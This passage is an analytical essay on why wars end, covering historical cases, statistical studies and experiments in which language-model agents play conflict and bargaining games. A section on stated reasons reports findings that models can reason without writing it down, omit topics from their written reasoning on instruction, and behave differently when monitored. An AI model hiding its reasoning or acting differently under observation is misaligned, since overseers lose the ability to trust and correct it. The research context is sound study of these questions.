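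Iraq's demands changed quickly once the bombing began. Before the war, Saddam had said he would leave Kuwait only as part of a general peace in the Middle East. After almost a month of bombing, Iraq accepted a United Nations resolution calling for its withdrawal, but with many conditions. Just before the ground war, it agreed to withdraw unconditionally within three weeks. By then Bush wanted the withdrawal done in one week, which would have forced the Iraqis to abandon almost all their heavy equipment. After four days of ground fighting, Iraq accepted much worse terms than it could have had before the war.

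This is strong evidence of learning, because Saddam's expectations are on record and the war contradicted them. But the bombing was also destroying his army, so some of his concessions may reflect real weakness rather than better information. The final disagreement was also partly a commitment problem, since giving up the equipment would have left Iraq weaker. Weisiger treats this as a separate and minor matter because such shifts in power are over in days.

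The war between Britain and Iran avoids some of these difficulties. Iran took the Afghan city of Herat in October 1856, although Britain had forced it to give up similar attempts in 1838 and 1852. The shah had some reason to think Britain would not fight this time, because it had annexed the Punjab in the 1840s, which gave British India a more defensible frontier and made Herat less important.

Britain landed troops on the Persian Gulf coast and won one significant battle inland. Less than three months after the fighting began, the two governments signed a peace in which Iran gave up Herat. No British force had gone near the city, and Iran's army was still there. So the shah probably settled because he had learned that Britain was willing to fight, though records of this war are thin.

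Weisiger's account of the Paraguayan War gives more weight to fear of the future. Paraguay reached the sea by rivers that ran through Argentina and Uruguay, and it had kept its independence by playing Brazil and Argentina off against each other. In the early 1860s the two countries began to cooperate, and Brazil intervened in Uruguay with Argentine support. López, Paraguay's ruler, feared that they would cut his country off and later divide it between them. According to one of his European advisers, he said that if there was no war with Brazil now, "we shall have one at a less convenient time for ourselves".

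López was also too optimistic. He had the best army in the region, and he expected help from Justo José de Urquiza, a powerful Argentine governor who had hinted he would side with Paraguay. Urquiza stayed loyal to Argentina. If optimism alone explained the war, López should have scaled back his aims when he learned this, but Weisiger sees no sign that he did. He began to seek talks only in 1866, after his enemies had forced their way into Paraguay and he could no longer hope to reverse what had happened in Uruguay. This evidence is weaker than that from the Gulf War, because López never set out clear demands that a historian could follow over time.

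By the time López was ready to talk, Brazil's emperor had forbidden any negotiation with him. The Brazilians had not been planning to take over Paraguay, and they saw his attack as proof that he was aggressive by nature, as in Weisiger's dispositional commitment problem. Argentina's leaders, who did hope to annex Paraguay, understood what López feared and remained willing to negotiate.

Learning seems to have ended the Iran-Iraq War, which a commitment problem had kept going. Iraq attacked in 1980, while Iran was weak after its revolution. Iran then refused for years to make peace while Saddam Hussein was in power, but it accepted a ceasefire in 1988. Ayatollah Khomeini compared the ceasefire to drinking poison and said that victory was impossible without a major military build-up. He also warned Iranians to prepare for another Iraqi attack, so he apparently trusted Saddam no more than before.

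He had learned that Iran could not remove Saddam. Weisiger admits that this reading is speculative, because little is known about the Iranian government's private discussions. If it is right, an observer who saw only that Iran stopped fighting after learning about its chances would have been wrong about why it had kept fighting.

### Learning as the fighting goes on

Case studies can follow a government's beliefs through a war, but they cover only a few wars. In *Learning from the Battlefield* (2016), Weisiger looked for signs of learning across many wars, using new data on when each country's soldiers died in every interstate war on a standard list. Settlement was more likely after more extensive fighting, and countries were more likely to make concessions when their battlefield results had worsened. Short bursts of intense fighting did not make settlement more likely.

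All three results fit the idea that governments learn gradually from a long run of evidence. The first two would also appear if the parties were wearing each other out, because a country that has fought longer and is losing is often weaker as well as better informed. The result for short bursts is better at distinguishing the two explanations, because a sudden rise in deaths should push governments towards peace if they settle mainly because current losses are too painful.

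The article also finds that new leaders with no political ties to whoever was in power when the war began were more likely to take office when it was going badly, and more likely to end it. Weisiger argues that a change of leader is sometimes part of how a country responds to bad news, especially in autocracies. The old leader may refuse to act on the news, but it helps bring someone to power who will. This seems plausible, although a new leader may also find it easier to settle because he won't be blamed for starting the war.

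In *Settling It on the Field*, Ramsay (2008) found less evidence that battles teach governments about their chances of winning. He used a US Army dataset of 379 battles in twentieth-century wars, divided the larger wars into 35 pairs of opponents, and examined after which battle each pair stopped fighting. He measured how much the two sides had learned by the number of days they had spent in battle.

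He reasoned that if battles reveal strength, each day of fighting should make peace more likely. If war instead reveals resolve, the chance of peace should rise at first, as governments that were bluffing give up, and then fall, because the remaining opponents are willing to fight.

In the data, the chance that the fighting would end rose over the first 30 or 40 battle days. It then fell for a long time and rose steeply only in the very longest conflicts, perhaps because one side was exhausted. After 250 to 300 battle days, the two sides were less likely to stop than after their first battle. Unexpectedly one-sided battles had no statistically significant effect. Ramsay concluded that the data gave little support for learning about strength and fairly robust support for screening by resolve. His results don't count against hidden information in general, but they suggest that something else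 keeps the longest wars going.

Even this conclusion is rather uncertain. The 35 pairs give only 35 endings from which to estimate a complicated curve, and very few came after hundreds of days of battle. When Ramsay allows for differences between wars and decades, the curve keeps its shape but is no longer statistically significant. The dataset mostly covers wars involving Western powers or Israel and leaves out naval battles. It also doesn't distinguish a settlement from the collapse of one side, so the steep rise at the end of the curve could be a rise in defeats.

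The test also depends on what pattern we expect learning about strength to produce. The later part of Ramsay's curve is close to the U shape that Fearon and Jin's later model predicts for hidden strength. In Fey's examples, bad news raises the risk of war, which is another reason not to expect the chance of peace to rise steadily. The chance of peace could also fall only because the conflicts that were easier to settle ended first.

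This may be why Ramsay and Weisiger reached different conclusions about long fighting. Weisiger's later data cover far more wars, record deaths instead of days, and let him study settlements in particular. His data seem to be better evidence on whether fighting helps governments settle, but neither dataset records what the governments believed.

### When governments talk

In many of the models, governments also learn from refused offers, but real governments seldom have the chance. The data in *Words of War*, drawn from more than 350 sources, cover 92 wars between 1823 and 2003, day by day. The two sides were negotiating on only 17 percent of the days. This fits Fearon's claim that wars include long periods without serious offers, and it suggests that governments have to learn mostly from the fighting.

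About a quarter of the 189 separate periods of negotiation ended the war. Talks that the warring governments sought themselves ended it 34 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for talks that came about mainly through outside pressure. Governments may join such talks to please a mediator or to gain time, so a failed round does not show that anyone refused a serious offer.

Before 1945, governments were more likely to start negotiating when the battles of the previous 60 days had clearly favoured one side, and those talks were also more likely to succeed. In later wars, the start of talks was no longer linked to recent battles, and governments negotiated on 28 percent of the days, up from 11 percent. *Words of War* attributes the change to the United Nations and the other institutions that now press governments to negotiate. But talks in the later wars were still more likely to bring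 peace when recent battles had favoured one side.

Two wars between much the same opponents differed in how much the sides negotiated while fighting. In 1897, Greece and Turkey did not negotiate until the Turks were clearly winning. During the fighting over Cyprus in 1974, outsiders kept the parties talking almost constantly, but the talks achieved little until Turkey had made large territorial gains.

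All this fits the idea that one-sided battles bring the parties' expectations closer together. It also fits the simpler explanation that the losing side settles because it has lost the ground it was fighting for. The other side may have learned about Turkey's strength from its advance in Cyprus, but the advance also left Turkey holding much more of the island.

Measuring talks and battles takes some judgement. Estimates of the casualties in one battle of the Paraguayan War range from 7,000 to 16,000, which is one reason *Words of War* counts victories and defeats instead of deaths. The book also states that the war had no negotiations, although Weisiger describes a meeting at which López discussed terms with Argentina's president and Brazil's general walked out. Whether that meeting counts as a negotiation depends on the definition, but the choice matters a good deal for conclusions about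 López.

### Help from international organizations

The kind of outside help that shortens a conflict can also help identify the obstacle to ending it. Shannon, Morey and Boehmke studied 1,669 disputes between pairs of states from 1950 to 2000 in *The Influence of International Organizations on Militarized Dispute Initiation and Duration*. Most were much smaller than wars, and some involved only threats of force. Pairs of states that belonged to more of the same international organizations had shorter disputes. An increase from 17 to 36 shared memberships, for example, lowered the predicted share of disputes lasting at least 100 days by about five percentage points.

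Shannon and colleagues then looked separately at organizations that can help enforce a settlement and those that can provide information about their members. Shared membership in the enforcing organizations was associated with shorter disputes. Shared membership in the informing organizations had no clear effect on length but was associated with fewer disputes. The researchers conclude that organizations shorten disputes by easing commitment problems, not by supplying information.

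The evidence for this contrast is weak. The information list has only five organizations, including the United Nations, NATO and the European Union, and all five are also on the commitment list of 27. The estimate for the information list is so imprecise that the true effect could be zero, or could exceed the estimated effect of the commitment list. The study therefore gives some reason to think that enforcement helps, but hardly any to rule out that information does too.

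Enforcement can also help end a war in more than one way. In July 1969 El Salvador invaded Honduras. The Organization of American States called for a ceasefire, sent observers and then threatened sanctions on El Salvador's coffee exports. El Salvador began to withdraw in early August. Shannon and colleagues think this helped with a commitment problem, because sanctions would have made breaking a deal costly. But the threat also made further fighting more costly, which widens the bargaining range whatever caused the conflict.

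They also found that unmeasured factors that made a dispute more likely to begin tended to make it shorter, which hints at hidden resolve. They suggest that some states start a dispute as a bluff and back down once real fighting seems likely. Ramsay gives a similar explanation for the early endings in his data.

### The war in Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began in February 2022. More than four years later, in *How do wars end?*, Strachan (2026) still counted the war among three that Europe would like to see ended. He observes that starting a war is much easier than ending one, and that ending one is usually slow and sometimes brings new escalation before peace.

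By Weisiger's standard, a war this long and deadly probably involves a commitment problem. Ukraine has reason to fear that Russia would use a ceasefire to prepare another attack, and Russia may fear that Ukraine would use one to become stronger with Western help. When the two sides negotiated in the spring of 2022, Ukraine asked for security guarantees from other countries. It would have had less need for them if it had thought the only problem was that Russia had misjudged Ukraine's strength.

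Misjudgement explains Russia's invasion of Ukraine better than it explains the length of the war. Russian troops advanced on Kyiv in the first weeks and withdrew after failing to take it, so Russia's leaders must have learned quite early that Ukraine was stronger than they had thought. If misjudgement had been the only obstacle to a settlement, the war would probably not have gone on for years.

It was harder to learn from battles how long Western governments would keep paying for Ukraine's defence or how many losses Russia would accept. While these were uncertain, each side could hope to outlast the other. Russia may also have hidden how much of Ukraine it wanted, and Spaniel and Bils found that this kind of private information comes out especially slowly.

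The length of the war is therefore good evidence against a simple misjudgement of military strength, but it doesn't show whether the cause was a commitment problem or a contest of resolve. The two governments' private estimates would help more. If Russian leaders expected each year that Western support would collapse within the next, hidden resolve would explain much of the war's length. If they had stopped expecting a collapse and fought on because they feared a stronger Ukraine, a commitment problem would be the better explanation.

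## What AI agents reveal when they stop or keep fighting

Researchers who set two AI agents against each other can ask each agent for its estimates before every move, and can run the same fight as often as they like. They also decide what information each agent gets, what it loses by fighting and what offers it can make. Historians seldom know what a government privately expected from a war, and they can't run the war again with one fact changed. In most recent experiments, the agents are large language models. A program describes the situation in words, and the model generates its next move.

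This control helps only if the agents have a way to settle and if they respond sensibly to what they learn. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that either condition can fail.

### Why AI systems might fight each other

In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (2022), Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni asked which of Fearon's explanations of war would still apply to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI systems that are at least roughly as capable as people in most kinds of work.

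Private information looks like the easiest cause of conflict for AI agents to remove. Japan in 1904 had no good way to prove how strong its army was without giving away its plans. An AI agent might let its opponent inspect a copy of it. Clifton suggests that if a full inspection would expose a weakness, both agents could send copies to examine each other and report back only what the agents need to reach a deal.

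Agents sometimes reveal private information simply because they can prove it. Suppose an agent's chance of winning is 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and it can prove the figure at no cost. An agent at 0.7 will do so to get better terms. Its opponent then takes silence to mean 0.3 or 0.5, so an agent at 0.5 also gains by proving its strength. Only an agent at 0.3 then has a reason to stay silent, so the opponent can infer that a silent agent is at 0.3. The argument fails if proof is impossible, or if an agent can't prove its strength without also revealing something it needs to hide.

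Clifton gives several reasons why advanced systems might fight anyway. They may be able to start a destructive conflict before they can build successors that others can inspect. Building them may also take long enough for a rival to get ahead. A very complex system's willingness to fight may be impossible to summarize, so an opponent could discover it only by running simulations that take a lot of computation. Simulated fights would then supply the information that Wagner thought states get from battles.

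Even perfect disclosure wouldn't prevent every conflict. Suppose A binds itself to accept no less than 0.6 of a prize, not knowing that B has just bound itself to accept no less than 0.5. They may agree about who is stronger, but their demands add up to 1.1, and by the time they learn this, neither can back down. Clifton calls this miscoordination. To an observer, A and B would look like agents that love fighting, but either would stop if it got what it had demanded.

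Training could also produce a real preference for conflict. Suppose a training process keeps whichever of two agents scores higher. An agent that gives up 1 point to make its opponent lose 3 gains 2 points relative to that opponent, so the process is more likely to keep it. Clifton compares this to the evolution of spite in animals. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) also lists selection pressures, along with information asymmetries and problems of commitment and trust, among the things that can go wrong between AI agents.

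### Crises without a way to settle

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The side that chose the more aggressive option gained territory, roughly in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a large enough lead won the game outright.

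Every turn, the program showed each model its side's share of the two countries' conventional and nuclear power. Each model also had a briefing on the opposing leader and a record of what the opponent had announced and done over the last five turns. The program didn't show them how far the opponent was prepared to go. They also couldn't tell when an opponent's move was an accident, because the simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level move with a more extreme one and informed only the side that had made it.

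Payne reports that 18 games (86 percent) ended in a knockout, though his breakdown by type of scenario adds up to 19. The model that was ahead when time ran out won the rest. No model ever used any of the eight options for giving ground, not even a symbolic gesture of restraint. The mildest move any model made was to return to the starting positions, which accounted for 6.9 percent of choices.

Payne finds this remarkable and somewhat alarming, and suggests that training may have made the models unable to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The rules of the game probably explain some of it. A game could end only in a territorial victory, a surrender, an all-out nuclear exchange or a time limit. The models could propose a ceasefire, but neither that nor an agreement to split the territory would have ended the game. Any concession also gave territory to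 an opponent that didn't make a matching one.

The territory was also zero-sum, so the game had no bargaining range. Even a model that learned exactly how resolute its opponent was would have had nothing to agree to. The knockouts are therefore very weak evidence of whether hidden resolve kept the two sides fighting.

### Attacks that teach nothing

Agents can't learn by fighting in the game in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), because the first attack ends the game. In each period, every agent either attacks or does nothing. An agent does best by attacking while the other does nothing. Peace is second best, a mutual attack is third, and being attacked while doing nothing is worst. All agents know this ranking. Four models played 20 games each in four versions of the game.

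| Version | Games with an attack | Attacks that came in the first period |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, length unknown | 52 of 80 | 51 |
| Three agents, length unknown | 65 of 80 | 59 |
| Two agents, told there are ten periods | 80 of 80 | 60 |
| Two agents, length unknown, public messages | 34 of 80 | 33 |

Anthropic's Sonnet never attacked in the basic version of Chupilkin's experiment. When Chupilkin changed one sentence of the instructions to tell Sonnet the game would last ten periods, every one of its games ended in an attack. The known ending can explain this, but a love of attacking can't, because Sonnet could have attacked just as easily before. Nobody has anything to lose by attacking in the last period, so there is no peace to protect in the ninth, and the same reasoning runs back to the first. This is a commitment problem, since it wouldn't have arisen if the agents could have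 promised not to attack.

Exchanging messages cut the number of attacks by about a third, even though neither agent had any secret strength or costs. Each was unsure what the other would do, and non-binding promises apparently made restraint seem safer. Someone who saw only the drop in attacks might wrongly conclude that private information had caused them.

### Bargaining over a secret without a fight

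In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had LLM agents bargain when one side had private information, though the agents had no way to fight. The buyer knows whether demand for a product is high or low, while the seller thinks the two are equally likely. They take turns proposing a quantity and a payment for up to ten rounds. A later deal is worth less to both, and if they never agree, both get nothing.

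Across nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, 98.9 percent of the negotiations ended in a deal. Liang and Xu calculated that rational parties would have needed 1.25 rounds on average, but the models took 2.98.

A seller or an outside observer could learn hardly anything about the buyer from how long the models' talks lasted, which suggests that the extra rounds were not time the seller needed to learn the truth. A buyer with low demand is the tougher type here because it has less to gain from a deal. With rational parties, buyers with high demand settle in the first round and buyers with low demand take 1.51 rounds on average, so a refusal is evidence of low demand. The models took 2.88 rounds when demand was high and 3.08 when it was low.

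The most capable models also took longer than the least capable, 3.25 rounds against 2.75, and reached better deals. Liang and Xu think these models used the extra rounds to search for good terms. They didn't tell the seller the buyer's demand in any of their ten sets of experiments, so we don't know how much of the delay would disappear if the seller knew it.

None of these studies infers the cause of a conflict from the way it ended. Agents fight but don't settle in Payne's study, they settle but don't fight in Liang and Xu's, and Chupilkin's ends as soon as one side attacks. A proper test would need agents that can't see each other's strength, can fight several rounds with losses in each, and can make binding offers between rounds. It would also need newer models, since companies have replaced the ones tested here and the replacements may behave differently.

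### What the inference assumes about an agent

Suppose someone ran that experiment, and two agents stopped fighting soon after learning the truth about each other. We could conclude that ignorance had kept them fighting only if we assumed that each agent updates its beliefs on new evidence, compares a settlement with what it expects from fighting on, and is able to stop.

Researchers disagree about whether language models update their beliefs properly. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) measured models' beliefs about a hidden fact, such as what type of opponent they faced or which card it held in a simple form of poker, and compared each change in those beliefs with the change that Bayes' rule required. The match got worse as the interaction went on. This result fits poorly with theories of learning by fighting, which depend on beliefs becoming more accurate the longer a war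 lasts. A model whose updating had broken down by the thirtieth round might fight on when a rational party with the same evidence would have settled.

By contrast, *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues that one can treat language models as approximately Bayesian learners. The evidence it cites comes from repeated, stationary settings, where what is being learned stays the same. It must also assume that the model never gives zero probability to something that can happen. Both conditions are reasonable in a repeated game with fixed types, but they are less safe in a war, because armies shrink and an opponent may do something it has never done before.

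In one game with a 20-turn limit in Payne's simulation, GPT-5.2 spent 18 turns acting with restraint, often doing less than it had announced. On turn 19 it chose a campaign of nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out nuclear war. Its opponent, Gemini, had just predicted a conventional offensive, citing GPT-5.2's record. A perfect Bayesian might have made the same mistake, since the record supported that prediction. But in another game Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might conceal a real strike, and still forecast only a threat. Gemini apparently used the evidence when describing its opponent but not when making its forecast.

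Agents may not compare their options, so they may accept a deal that is worse than walking away or reject one that is better. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, although they were instructed to reject such offers and walking away would have cost them nothing. The best models never did this. A weak model's acceptance therefore doesn't show that it preferred the deal to walking away.

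Some agents may be inclined to stop fighting regardless of what they learn. *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025) had language models play a war of attrition, in which players compete for a prize by holding out until someone quits. The games tended to end early even when the models had no special training for it. If an agent would have quit on the third turn whatever it saw, a settlement on that turn is not evidence that it had learned anything.

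An agent may also keep fighting because of what it has already lost. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025), which examines whether language models do it too, gives the example of two friends who drive through a snowstorm to a basketball game because the tickets were expensive. Other explanations include feeling responsible for the original decision and believing that success is close. Past losses can't be recovered, so they shouldn't affect the choice between settling and fighting on. An agent that counts them will fight longer the worse the war has gone, and someone who expects it to learn from defeat could easily mistake this for a love of fighting.

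### Deadlines, orders and borrowed stories

An agent may also stop or keep fighting because of how the experimenter set up the game. Half of Payne's games with a deadline ended within two turns of it. GPT-5.2 lost all its games against other models without a deadline and won 75 percent of them with one, mostly by escalating much further. Payne points out that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the rest of the scenario. Still, an ending just before the last turn isn't good evidence that the two agents had come to understand each other.

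Instructions can have an even more direct effect. In one scenario, Payne told the models that "there is no partial victory, winner takes all". In another, a model playing the rising power cited the instruction that its opportunity might not come again as the reason it had to press its advantage. Payne found reasoning about closing windows of opportunity in every game of this kind, and counts it as support for the theory that shifting power causes war. It is at least as good evidence that models do what their instructions suggest. Liang and Xu's prompts stated how patient each side was, and these figures accounted for 90 percent of the explained variation in how the parties split the gains.

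The models may also have been imitating what they learned from. Their training text includes histories, thrillers and books on nuclear strategy, so they may continue a war story the way such stories usually go. Payne modelled his two countries on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. He argues against the imitation explanation that the three models behaved very differently with the same profiles, and that models imitating the real Cold War would have been more cautious. That is a fair reply to the claim that the setting dictated what happened, but it doesn't rule out that each model was following a different story.

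One could test for imitation by changing only the wording of the contest. A contest over provinces could be described instead as two firms competing for warehouse space, with the same payoffs. If the agents settle over warehouses but fight over provinces, neither hidden information nor a commitment problem can explain the difference, since both are the same in the two versions.

### Why an agent's stated reasons are weak evidence

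Researchers can ask language models to explain their decisions, which seems a much simpler way to find out why they fight. Payne collected about 780,000 words of such explanations. He had each model assess the situation, forecast the opponent's move and then choose its own, so that it could not make up its reasoning after the decision.

But an agent can write down a reason before acting without that reason causing the action. Payne found evidence both for and against a link between what agents wrote and what they did. Claude described a limit to how far it would escalate and kept to it. In the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 described its worsening position accurately but did little about it. Chupilkin warns that his agents' private explanations are text produced under instructions and don't give direct access to a stable state of mind. When the agents knew the game would last ten periods,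 every game ended in an attack, yet only 27.3 percent of the explanations mainly reasoned back from the last period. The two figures need not match, because some of the other explanations came from periods in which an agent was still waiting. Still, anyone who relied on the most common explanation could have missed that the only change was the agents' knowledge of the game's length.

The problem may be growing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models before their release, found that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the full paper by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), reports that some are weakening faster than the researchers expected.

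Two of the results reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) matter most for explanations of fighting. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that any earlier model in the tests could solve this way would take such a student about 6 minutes. Deciding whether to accept an offer is usually much easier than a 40-minute problem, so a model could probably work out the whole decision without writing any of it down.

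Recent models are also better than older ones at leaving a topic out of their written reasoning when told to, though they still have difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and doesn't report how often it happens in ordinary use, so the result isn't evidence that models routinely hide their reasons. But 凤凰网科技 also reports that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored. Even an agent's actions may therefore be a poor guide to what it would do unobserved.

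The experimenter can still use an agent's stated reasons to decide what to test. If an agent writes that it is fighting because its opponent would attack again later, the experimenter can make a later attack impossible and see whether the agent stops.

### Copying a paused fight

An experimenter can pause a fight between AI agents, save its complete state and continue it several times from the same point. By running these copies without any disclosure, the experimenter can count how many fights end anyway, a number the observer in the earlier Bayesian example had to guess.

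The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose researchers pause 200 fights in which two agents are using up their resources over a prize, and make two copies of each fight. In the first copy, they tell each agent its opponent's true type. In the second, they send each agent a message of the same length with no new information. Within the next ten turns, 140 of the 200 fights stop in the first set of copies and 50 in the second.

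In the first set, 140 fights, or 70 percent, ended with the disclosure, but 25 percent stopped without it, perhaps because the agents were running out of resources or had already learned enough. The disclosure therefore accounts for the difference of 45 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9 points for this many fights.

The figure of 45 is a net effect. Suppose 5 of the 50 fights that stopped without disclosure went on when the agents learned the truth, perhaps because one of them discovered that its opponent would soon be dangerous. Disclosure must then have stopped 50 fights and prolonged 5. A single pair of copies can't prove how disclosure affected a particular fight, since language models usually choose their words partly at random and two identical copies may end differently. Running each copy 20 times would help. If one fight stops 18 times out of 20 with disclosure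 and 4 times without it, the experimenter has good evidence of how disclosure affects that fight, as well as the average.

The message without information is important because any interruption could remind an agent that stopping is possible. Both messages should therefore mention that the agent can settle. The agents also have to believe the disclosure, because an agent that suspects a trick by its opponent will ignore it, and the researchers would then wrongly conclude that a lack of information wasn't the problem. They could reduce this risk by having the same source give the agents facts earlier in the fight that the agents can check for themselves.

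In a third set of copies, the program could enforce any deal the agents make without telling them anything new. Some fights might stop with either disclosure or enforcement alone. Those fights would have continued only because the agents both lacked information and couldn't enforce a deal, as in Fearon and Laitin's variant where the government doesn't know how hard the rebels would be to eliminate.

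### The fights that go on

Suppose that in each of the 60 fights that continued after disclosure, one agent refuses to stop, and the researchers now offer it the whole prize. In 48 of them, it stops. As with states, this mostly rules out a strong preference for fighting but leaves a mild one possible. The researchers should again run a second copy without the offer, because some of the 48 might have stopped anyway.

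The agents in the other 12 fights may have a taste for fighting, fear a later attack, or have misread the offer. Further replays could distinguish between these explanations by removing one possible cause at a time. The last three rows of the table continue the invented example.

| What the agent faces in the replay | Fights still going on | What it suggests about the agents that stop |
|---|---|---|
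| Disclosure of the opponent's type | 60 | They may have been fighting for lack of information |
| An offer of the whole prize as well | 12 | They wanted the prize |
| The program hands over the prize and has the agent say correctly what it now holds | 8 | They had misread or doubted the offer |
| The opponent permanently loses the ability to attack, and the agent can check this | 3 | They feared a later attack |
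| The program removes any instruction to win and all military language | 2 | They were following orders or a story |

To find out whether an agent wants to do harm or likes the fighting itself, the researchers could first make it give up more for each attack. An agent that values the fight should stop once it has to give up enough. One that keeps attacking no matter how much it gives up may just be repeating its last move, which is common in software and hardly counts as a preference. If the agent does stop, the researchers could then let it attack an opponent that loses nothing. An agent that wants to do harm should lose interest, while one that likes the fighting itself should carry on. The researchers would also have to make sure the agent expects no further games with anyone who knows what it did, since it might be attacking to protect its reputation.

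More than 2 of the 200 agents may still have a preference for conflict, because an agent with a mild preference would probably have stopped when it got the whole prize. Offering a smaller share could reveal a mild preference. The right size is easier to find here than in a real war because the experimenter can estimate an agent's chance of winning by running the fight to the finish a few hundred times.

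The 50 fights that stopped without disclosure are also worth replaying. Restoring both agents' losses in the replay would show which fights ended from exhaustion. If a fight stopped near a turn limit, a replay with a later limit would show whether the deadline ended it.

Researchers can also restart copies from before the first attack to separate what started a fight from what kept it going. They can make the same disclosure before the fighting starts in some copies and on turn 20 in others. If the disclosure prevents the fight but doesn't stop it later, the fighting itself must have created a new obstacle.

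The method doesn't work well for agents that deal with people or live websites, because a copy has to include both agents' memories and everything around them. A strange message mid-fight may also make a model suspect a test, and AISI's results suggest that this suspicion could change its behavior. Researchers could check for this by routinely sending similar messages in every fight.

Some of the material already exists, since Payne has put his simulation's code and results online. In 86 percent of the games, at least one side escalated by accident, and its opponent couldn't know that the escalation wasn't deliberate. One could restart each of these games from that point and, in half the copies, tell the opponent it was an accident. But the rules would first have to let the models make peace, or the result wouldn't show why they kept fighting.
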